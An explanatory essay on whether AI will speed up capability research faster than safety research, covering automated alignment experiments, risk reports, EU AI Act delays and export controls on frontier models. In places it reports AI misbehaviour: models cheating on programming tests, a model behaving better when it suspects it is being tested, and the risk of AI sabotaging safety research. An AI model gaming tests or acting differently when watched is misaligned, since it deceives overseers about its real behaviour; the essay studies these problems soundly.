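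A long chain of insights is still vulnerable to mistakes. If a theory needs ten insights in a row, and researchers judge each one correctly 90% of the time, they get all ten right only 35% of the time. With 99% accuracy on each insight, they get all ten right 90% of the time. AI can therefore speed up this work only as far as someone can reliably tell good results from bad ones.

### Which results people can check

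The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He sorts research by how people judge it. Some research only requires people to raise a score. In ordinary experimental science, researchers also have to interpret their results, but a wrong interpretation tends to produce a prediction that fails. Conceptual research has no experiment or formal proof to test an answer before people have to rely on it, so they judge the answer by thinking and arguing about it.

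| Work | How people judge it | Example in capability research | Example in safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | The number improves | Predicting text more accurately | Making a model refuse more harmful requests |
| Ordinary experiment | Predictions succeed or fail | Finding out why a training method works | Giving a model a known flaw and testing whether others can detect it |
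| Conceptual argument | Thought and debate | Planning a route to general AI | Deciding which dangers to prepare for |

Conceptual work is the hardest to check because the right answer is never revealed afterwards. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, just as philosophers still disagree about basic questions. Without agreed examples of good work, a developer has no reliable signal for training a model to produce more. The model may instead learn to write arguments that match its graders' opinions. Reviewers can usually assume that a human colleague has made an honest attempt, but they have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to rely more on judging the argument itself.

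Carlsmith considers much of safety research ordinary experimental science rather than conceptual work, and about as hard to judge as biology or physics. He says that capability research also needs more judgement than people assume. Companies that want AI to cure diseases or design products will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems, and alignment researchers can borrow their solutions. He warns that these solutions could come too late if AI automates capability research before the rest of science.

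The gap between the two fields' speedups then depends on how much of each field's work is conceptual. If conceptual work takes up 30% of the time in safety research and 5% in capability research, and AI does not speed it up at all, the bottleneck formula limits safety research to 3.3 times its current speed and capability research to 20 times. These shares are invented, and people disagree about the real ones. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual work is almost the only alignment research that matters, while others think it is irrelevant.

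Carlsmith proposes starting with the part of alignment research that people can check. Researchers would first build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He hopes this will mainly take more experiments of the kind researchers already do. These systems could then test ways of judging difficult arguments, such as having AIs debate each other, or improve tools for looking inside a model to see whether it is misleading people. Better checking would speed up the conceptual work. The plan fails if the AI systems sabotage the research, and Carlsmith adds that it needs time and computing power that companies may not provide.

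Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, is less hopeful, mainly because capability is easier to score than safety. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to fix problems in real software, the best models went from about 20% at its release in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Automated researchers can optimise directly for a score like that. The properties people want in a safe system, such as not deceiving them and accepting correction, are hard to define and harder to score. Somebody also has to decide what a system should do when two people entitled to instruct it disagree, and capability researchers face no equivalent question.

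Models cheat on programming tasks, for example by getting around the tests that check their code, so Lermen's claim that a model cannot fake high performance is too strong. This cheating slows capability research too. Lermen acknowledges that some areas of safety research have benchmarks, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The more important difference is how people discover that a score is misleading. If a model programs worse than its score suggests, customers soon find out, but a hidden flaw in its goals might not show until the model has an opportunity to do serious harm.

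### A forecast with seven factors

Wehner's 2026 forecast combines these considerations with several others. Wehner asked which areas of AI research will be first to advance ten times as fast as they do with current tools. To show why the order matters, Wehner imagined capability research reaching that pace in 2030 and alignment research reaching it in 2032. If alignment research kept its ordinary pace until then, capability research would make twenty years' worth of ordinary progress in those two years, while alignment research would make two.

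The forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capability research. The safety areas are interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI whose work people cannot judge unaided), AI control (limiting the damage from AI that may be working against its developers) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The capability areas are pretraining algorithms, later stages of training, data, efficiency, and the software that lets models act as agents. Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI should speed up the area more easily, and took a weighted average. The capability areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21.

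The table averages Wehner's scores within each group. The last column gives each factor's share of the 1.24-point difference, with a minus sign where the factor favours safety.

| Factor | Weight | Capability | Safety | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 1.18 |
| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.1 | −1.05 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 0.38 |
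| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 0.08 |

The two factors with the largest weights nearly cancel out, and together account for only 0.13 points of the difference. Capability researchers get much clearer feedback, but their experiments need far more computing power, so extra AI researchers help them less. Most of the rest of the difference comes from three factors with smaller weights: the need for insight, the risk of sabotage and the incentives of companies.

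Capability's lead over safety is fairly robust to changes in a single weight. The weight on computing power would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.5, more than double that of any other factor, for safety to come out ahead. If feedback had no weight, capability would still lead, though by less than 0.1 points. But a reader who gave somewhat more weight to computing power and less to sabotage and incentives could reach a tie without any one change looking extreme.

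All these numbers are judgements. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast, skimmed papers from each area, and averaged personal scores with those of three chatbots, giving the personal scores more weight. The averaged scores are not speed-up factors, so a lead of 1.24 points could mean a few months or many years. Wehner calls the conclusions uncertain and notes that a large enough advance in AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time.

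Averaging also hides bottlenecks. Alignment theory has the lowest total of the ten areas, at 4.04, but nearly three quarters of that comes from its perfect score for needing no computing power. Its score for feedback is 1.4. In a weighted average, a low need for computing power can compensate for results that nobody can check, but ten thousand AI theorists would be of little use if nobody could tell which of them was right. The same criticism applies to pretraining, where good feedback compensates for a severe shortage of computing power. Wehner also leaves out how easily researchers can divide up the work, which was the centre of Yudkowsky's argument.

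The scores for individual safety and capability areas overlap more than the averages suggest. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), AI control (5.78) and interpretability (5.53) all score higher than pretraining algorithms (5.37). If those scores are right, AI could speed up the detection and containment of dangerous systems sooner than it speeds up one of the main sources of new capability. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster in 2026, so the comparison with pretraining is a poor basis for that hope.

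### Where safety research could gain first

In May 2026 Kumar argued in a forum post that mathematics could give safety research a head start. Kumar expected AI to be nearly superhuman at well-specified mathematical problems by early 2027, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did not expect a fully automated programmer until mid-2028 or a superhuman AI researcher until the end of that year. In between, people's ability to prove things about AI systems and their outputs might grow faster than the systems' capabilities.

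Proof would also make checking easier, as it does for software. And a theory may help safety research more than capability research, because developers can improve a model's capabilities by trial and error, while some safety measures have to work the first time.

The proofs of late 2026 support the part of Kumar's forecast about mathematics. The head start it predicted is less certain, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed over about the same period. Several people who replied to the post thought Kumar had misidentified the bottleneck. One said there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI, and that turning a real problem into a mathematical one is usually most of the work. Engineers who verify software face the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they specify what a program should do, and nobody has an equivalent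 specification for an honest AI system.

Kumar agreed that safety needs better concepts more than it needs more proofs, but expected that making proofs easier to produce would help people find those concepts. A theorist who can learn within an hour what a definition implies can discard bad definitions much faster. How much this helps depends on the question. Kumar thought that breaking a neural network down into understandable circuits was fairly close to a mathematical problem, but that the question of whether different moral starting points lead to the same conclusions was still far from one.

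Some safety researchers have also found that today's AI helps them more than they expected. In the post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher describes once thinking that making safety research ten times as fast would take AI so capable that it might itself seize power. The researcher changed their mind because most of their team's time went on a simple cycle of training small models with many different settings, looking at the results, adjusting the method and trying again. Agents could run much of that cycle without brilliant ideas. The researcher estimated that better tools, without better models, could make the work three to five times as fast as a year earlier.

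Two months later the author cut the estimated speed-up to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. The researchers also spent more of their time deciding which experiment to run. The revised estimate is still a real gain, and the author still thought the original expectation had been too low. But it is one researcher's judgment of one project, and the speed-up shrank as the work came closer to the systems that safety research is meant to protect people from.

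### Claude as an alignment researcher

The best-documented attempt to automate alignment research shows a similar pattern. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

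The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the one the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, a share of 0.5 would mean that the student reached 70% with only the teacher's help.

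Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. They used small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with about half a billion parameters and a student with about four billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. They shared a forum and a server that scored their attempts. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

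This is hard to convert into a speed-up factor, because the agents could build on the human results and put in far more hours than two people can in a week. Nobody knows how long the human researchers would have taken to reach 0.97, or whether they would have reached it. Still, $18,000 is very little for a result that two researchers had not come close to. Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. They also say that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If so, even agents that only follow up existing ideas could speed the field up considerably.

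Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task, but the result did not carry over to Anthropic's own production systems, as The Decoder reported. A method that agents develop on two small models can depend on quirks of those models, and agents that optimise for one score are especially likely to find such quirks. As with the interpretability project, the gain was largest where experiments were small and quick.

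The problem was also unusually easy to score. The server could grade each attempt because the researchers already knew the correct answers and the student's best possible score. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would have neither. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up work aimed at raising a score, which is Carlsmith's first category, but weak evidence about the rest of alignment research.

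Anthropic's next experiment, in August 2026, addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude agents had to train models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or falling for tricks that bypass their safeguards. The full report covers ten such failures. According to Anthropic, the agents improved the models' scores without making them less capable, and their methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

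The improvement also generalized better than in April. For deception, the best method still made a model safer in an audit that used long conversations instead of the benchmark's questions, and it worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to exploit the benchmark. It remains unclear whether the methods would work on the largest models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. The audit also measures only how a model behaves during testing.

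### What better test scores say about risk

Results like these may not show that safety research is keeping up, although a company could interpret them that way. Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and one reason is that models can recognise when they are being tested.

Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, but its internal activity showed signs of such awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed this internal signal, the model behaved somewhat worse, so part of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. A 2025 Google DeepMind study that Lermen also cites found no worrying level of such abilities in the models of that time. In open models, however, awareness of tests rises predictably with size.

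Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 29% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 3.6%. If its successor recognises 90%, they will measure 0.5%. The measured rate has fallen sevenfold with no change in behaviour in real use. Capability research alone can produce this apparent progress in safety, since a more capable model is better at telling a test from real work.

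Growth in use can outweigh a real improvement in behaviour. If a company halves the rate at which its agents take harmful actions but gives them ten times as much work, the number of harmful actions rises fivefold. Each action may also do more damage if the agents are more capable or have access to more important systems. A test score measures the rate, but cumulative risk also depends on how often the agents act and how much harm they could do.

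Anthropic's assessments of overall risk have become slightly less favourable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, raised the rating for high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it added that the evidence could still support "very low". By then, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally.

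Even a low risk rating does not show that safety research is keeping pace, because the risk may be low only because the models are too weak to do great harm. In that case, capability research is steadily removing the main protection. If the risk is low because alignment methods work, it can stay low as models improve, provided that the methods improve too. The higher rating is one company's judgement of its own models, and it doesn't show that the models are misaligned or that safety research has made no progress. But it came in the same year that Anthropic's agents did so well on alignment tasks, so good scores on those tasks do not necessarily mean that risk is falling.

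Tests in which someone else already knows the answer would provide more convincing evidence. For example, one team could secretly train a model to have a harmful goal, and another could try to find it without being told whether one existed. If AI assistance helped the second team succeed more often, and on larger models each year, safety research would have a measure of progress that a model could not improve merely by recognising an ordinary test. However, people would have chosen and planted these goals, and a goal that arose by itself during training might be harder to find.

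## Whether laws and institutions can keep pace

A test that exposes a model's hidden goal lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the result. When the company that built the model can't or won't act, governments have to, and they work in stages. Officials have to notice a danger, understand how serious it is and agree on a response. Legislators then pass a law, technical bodies write standards that explain how to comply with it, and regulators enforce it. AI could shorten part of every stage, but another part of each depends on people.

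| Stage | What AI could shorten | What sets a minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Searching research and incident reports; testing models before release | The attention of people with authority; access to the models |
| Understanding | Summarising evidence; forecasting a policy's effects | Officials' time to learn; harms that appear only in use |
| Agreeing | Finding compromises; checking whether others keep their word | Trust; elections; support at home |
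| Legislating | Drafting; sorting responses to consultations | Time for the public to respond; parliamentary timetables; court challenges |
| Writing standards | First drafts; comparison with existing standards | Consensus among companies, experts and public groups |
| Enforcing | Finding violations; sorting complaints | Staff; fair hearings and appeals; offenders abroad |

Suppose that a rule takes six years from proposal to enforcement, and that drafting and analysis take up 40% of that time (an invented share). If AI makes this work ten times as fast, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.56, so the rule takes three years and ten months. Also halving the time for everything else would bring the total down to about two years, but somebody would have to decide which consultations, votes or appeals to cut short.

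If each advance in AI looks modest, officials may never agree that something serious is happening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests choosing a trigger in advance, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Somebody outside the companies would have to measure this, because Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from its own models and counts work that Claude led rather than work it automated.

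Delay can also make agreement harder to reach. Before anyone knows which country will build the most powerful AI, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. A treaty that was possible early on may therefore be impossible two years later, even if the negotiators have excellent AI assistants by then.

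### An hour and forty minutes a day

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining that technology advanced exactly as it did from 1925 to 2025, but that everyone was awake for only 100 minutes a day. Someone normally awake for 1,000 minutes a day (16 hours and 40 minutes) would then have a tenth of the usual time to think about each new development, just as they would if technology advanced ten times faster and they kept their normal waking hours.

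The comparison works well for attention but less well for processes tied to the calendar. A century of very sleepy people would still include 25 US presidential elections, whereas a decade containing a century of technological progress would include two or three. A five-year treaty negotiation would take up a twentieth of the sleepy century but half of the fast decade. The thought experiment therefore understates the difficulty with elections and treaties. It probably overstates the burden of paperwork, because the sleepers would have to do all their own reading, while officials in the fast decade could leave much of it to AI.

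The same paper describes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as if it had happened ten times as fast. The thirteen days would have become 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

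His remark is good evidence that time to deliberate can change a decision. Many of the president's advisers at first favoured an air strike, and several days of argument moved most of them towards a naval blockade. But the example does not show that faster research would shorten a crisis. If invention alone had sped up, ships would still have taken as long to cross the Atlantic, and the two leaders would have had as long to exchange letters. The compressed version requires events to speed up while people do not. That is plausible when machines act by themselves, as in an attack on computer networks, but much less plausible when people are making demands of one another.

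A long crisis is also dangerous because it allows more time for things to go wrong. Every extra day in 1962 was another chance for an accident at sea or a mistaken warning, which is a form of state risk. A 31-hour crisis would have led to worse decisions but left less time for accidents and false warnings, and nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

### A quick ban and a postponed rulebook

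The European Union's AI Act shows how long general rules can take to come into force. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than five weeks before that date, the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval to postponing them, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, six years and eight months after the proposal, and to AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028.

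In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the European Commission defended the new dates as a way to have technical standards ready before the duties begin. The newsletter adamleonsmith says the standards were late because the subject was complex, some of the requirements had no precedent in existing standards, and the committee had to build consensus among an unusually large and diverse group. AI could help with the complexity, but it is harder to see how it would speed up consensus.

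In October 2025 the European standards bodies tried to catch up by adopting what they called an exceptional package of measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft at the public comment stage, the bodies would skip the formal vote, publish the standard, and leave any comments for the next version. These measures saved time by having fewer people draft and vote, not by having them work faster.

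Even after a standard is finished, companies can't rely on it as evidence that they comply until the European Commission has reviewed it against the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The standard on quality management was about to go out for public comment in October 2025. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, nearly a year after the comment stage was due to open.

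AI now advances further during a sixteen-month postponement than it used to. If it continued to advance at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those sixteen months would bring as much progress as 32 months did before. The standards would then apply to systems quite different from the ones they were written for.

Yet the law that postponed these duties also banned AI systems that make sexualised fake images, and this ban came quickly. In late December 2025 the company behind the chatbot Grok gave it a picture-editing feature, and users of the social network X flooded the site with such images of women and girls. Seck and Maier (2026) report in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that investigations into X followed almost immediately, and that by the end of March both the European Parliament and the Council wanted a ban. It applied from 2 December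 2026, eleven months after the scandal began.

It helped that legislators already had a suitable bill. The Commission had published its proposal to simplify the AI Act on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a few weeks before the need for a ban arose. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs in charge of the bill, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw it as a chance to fill a gap in the law. The ban was also narrow, and few politicians wanted to defend the apps. The next danger may arise when no bill is passing through parliament, or come from a product that many people value.

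Enforcement has not kept up so far. On the afternoon the EU ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Together the ten had received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The count was made on the first day, so it is little evidence of what fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover may achieve later. But the ban also took effect before the Commission had finished its guidelines on how it works. The draft was open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

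The ban may also miss much of the harm. The versions that Seck and Maier examined in March covered only realistic images of intimate body parts or sexual acts, so many of the Grok images, which showed women in bikinis, might have remained legal. Those versions also allowed systems with effective safeguards but gave little detail on what counted as effective. Bans of this kind are also aimed at apps, and if regulators shut one down, someone can build another on the same model. The Next Web reports that an audit of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, found that only 3% of the hosted tools it examined moderated their output.

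### Models withdrawn in an evening

Executive action can be much faster than legislation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities, and on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models and ruled out a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what companies may provide to foreigners, to two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

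According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred only foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the department's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

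A government can therefore act on a frontier model within hours, which undermines any claim that institutions are always too slow. That speed doesn't show whether the government acted well. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Either the order came after a dangerous model was already in public use, or Anthropic's customers lost a product for nearly three weeks over a misunderstanding.

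Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The criticism is persuasive because there had been time to set a threshold. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had noticed early that such models needed scrutiny, and both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but nobody had decided which test result would keep a model off the market.

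The order also influenced companies it did not name. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to compulsory licensing without a law, and that a president could use such power to favour some companies. The Center often criticises the administration, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

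A durable system would take longer to build. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress to lawfully create a compulsory scheme. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, a licensing law would also need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. Instead, the administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage of models as unresolved. Companies that have not seen the framework cannot prepare for it, and outsiders cannot check whether it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

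Switching a model off works only when one company controls every copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The American framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best ones in hacking ability. If so, withdrawing a model protects people for about that long, and the government would have to use those months to put other defenses in place, such as patches.

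### AI in government offices

Governments could respond faster if officials used AI as readily as the companies they regulate do. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that procurement and data rules made it hard for civil servants working on sensitive subjects in the United States and Britain to use the most powerful publicly available models. Disputes with suppliers can be another obstacle. Since February 2026 the US Department of Defense has been fighting Anthropic in court over the department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

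Where officials have AI tools, the measured gains are modest. In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes, that is a speed-up of about 1.06 times. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive. Both trials used tools that are now two years old, and today's agents can do far more of an analyst's work, but saving officials time does not bring forward the meetings at which ministers make decisions.

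AI can speed up only part of a public consultation. In 2025 the British government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and it found nearly the same themes as officials did. Such a tool can cut weeks of reading to hours, which helps when officials face several dangers at once. The public still needs time to hear about a proposal and write a reply. Governments could shorten that period, but people who had no chance to object may be less willing to accept the result.

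Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had small groups in Britain discuss divisive political questions. A language model wrote statements meant to win the whole group's support, and participants preferred them to statements by human mediators 56% of the time. The groups were also less divided afterwards. However, the participants were strangers with nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas a diplomat would need more than a well-worded statement to give up a weapons programme.

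International agreements often fail because neither side can reveal its secrets or trust the other's promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could help protect those secrets. Each side would tell its own AI system what it really wanted, and the systems would work out a deal, then delete everything except the agreement. Both governments would first have to trust the systems to delete the rest and favour neither side. That trust could take as long to build as trust in a human mediator, unless engineers could prove how the systems behave.

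Officials can check an AI system's forecasting record on questions that resolve within months, such as election results, but the most important questions about a new technology may not resolve until it is too late to use the answers. Politicians also may not want accurate forecasts. They can already consult impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty or shared views, and an AI system that flatters its user would make that habit worse.

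### Whether slow deployment buys time

Some researchers think that society will have time to adapt even if governments stay slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects the world only as fast as people adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than invention because organisations have to change their procedures, retrain their staff and learn where a system fails. Electric power took about forty years to raise factory productivity noticeably, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

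If new technology is deployed slowly, regulators can learn from small failures before large ones become possible. A hospital that tries a diagnostic system on one ward can stop using it when it misses a disease, and other hospitals can learn from the result. Slow deployment is therefore a safeguard against harms that grow with use, even without new laws.

Slow adoption is a less reliable safeguard against dangers that a few people can cause. Bostrom imagines a nuclear weapon that could be made from household materials and would need only one user. A criminal group can use a new exploit the day it gets one, without retraining thousands of staff. AI companies also adopt their own systems quickly, sometimes before releasing them. If such a system sabotaged research or escaped control, slow adoption in the rest of the economy would not prevent the harm.

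Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attackers face obstacles too, and that defenders can respond where the attacks happen, with better filters, patches and screening. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better at making a virus than those without it, which supports the claim about obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, so their analysis doesn't cover cases like submarine tracking, where only a few navies would have to adopt the technology.

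Their reliance on defenders is harder to justify, because slow deployment also delays protection. Organisations that take years to adopt a new AI system often also take months to install a patch. A cautious hospital may avoid the early mistakes of an untested diagnostic tool but leave its computers open to an attack that software companies already know how to stop.

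## Changing the order on purpose

People can change the order in which dangers and protections arrive by speeding up protective work, delaying dangerous work, or pausing capability research while safety research continues. A delay shortens the exposure gap only if work on the protection continues in the meantime, so it doesn't help when that work can't start until the danger appears.

### Speeding up protection

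Climate policy is the most familiar example. Governments subsidised solar panels and wind turbines for decades to make them cheap sooner, while taxes and emission limits slowed the use of fossil fuels. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) takes low-emission energy as a model for policy on other risky technologies, and groups protective technologies by how they lower risk. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology itself less harmful, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the technology itself, as a vaccine does against a pathogen. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, such as a wind turbine in place of a coal plant.

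Such a policy requires people to foresee what a technology will do, and they often can't. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory, which later became the basis of encryption that armies depend on. Sandbrink and colleagues answer that foresight is sometimes possible, and that the policy can still help after a harmful technology has spread. Solar power became cheap long after the harm from coal was obvious, and it still lowers emissions. That answer works for harms that build up gradually, but if the first use of a technology could be catastrophic, people have to act on a forecast.

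Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar policy in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants faster progress on technologies that favour defence in the physical world, in biology, on computer networks and in public debate. He also prefers defences that don't need a central authority to decide whom to protect. An air filter protects everyone in the room, whereas whoever runs a surveillance system can turn it against the public.

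The same discovery often helps both attackers and defenders, however. A model that predicts which viral variants will escape a vaccine could also help someone design such a variant. The value of research like this depends on whether it speeds up the protection more than the danger. If it brings the protection forward by three years and the danger by one, the exposure gap shrinks by two years. If slow deployment reverses those figures, the gap grows by two years. Air filters and proofs that software is correct compare well because they give attackers almost no help.

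Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought applied the idea to AI itself in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025). General progress will eventually make most applications of AI possible, but each one also needs its own training data, supporting software and willing users. If people prepare these in advance, they can use a protective application as soon as models are good enough. The proposal covers tools for forecasting and judgement, tools that help rivals reach and verify agreements, and tools aimed at a particular risk, such as automated safety research. Even a six-month head start could be valuable, because research running at ten times its usual pace would make five years of ordinary progress in that time.

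Companies will build the profitable tools anyway, so public money may not make those arrive much sooner. Software that automates safety research can also automate capability research, which uses many of the same methods. The proposal is therefore most convincing for tools that few customers would pay for and that do little to advance capabilities, such as a system for checking compliance with a treaty.

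### Giving defenders a model first

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which delayed attackers' access to a capability while the partners in Project Glasswing used it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's position was that the model was too powerful to release publicly.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had about two months before the public could use a similar model. They had somewhat longer before attackers could use one without safeguards, if open models are four to seven months behind in hacking ability. In that time, partners repaired an unknown number of flaws in their own products. Open-source maintainers moved much more slowly, and by late May had released patches for only about 100 of the roughly 1,600 flaws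 Anthropic had reported to them.

The delay cost Anthropic two months of sales and up to $100 million in usage credits. Organisations outside the programme had to defend themselves without the model, and many of them were smaller and worse protected than the partners. A private company also decided who counted as a defender, which is the kind of centralised decision that Buterin's version of the policy is meant to avoid. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* mentions accusations that the company was using fear as marketing.

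Even so, restricted release seems worth repeating because it is one of the few measures that give defenders a dual-use tool before attackers get it. Two months is long enough for a software company to search and repair its own code, but shorter than the median time organisations take to install a patch.

### Removing dangerous material from training

A company that publishes its model's weights can't restrict who gets the model, so it has to limit the model itself before release. When the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it left out material on cyberattacks. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

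The removal cancelled 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. If the two models had come out six months apart and the score had risen steadily, that would represent one month of progress. This may understate the effect, since points near the top of a test are usually harder to gain, and real attacks take many steps. If an attack needed five steps in a row and the scores were the chances of completing each one, the removal would cut the success rate from 61% to 35%. An attacker who could retry a failed step would lose much less.

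The removal doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general ability. On 3 December the model ranked first among open models on a broad index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The removal does hurt defenders, who need the same skills to test their own systems and now have a weaker free tool. They can still pay for a closed model, though volunteers who maintain open-source software may not be able to afford one.

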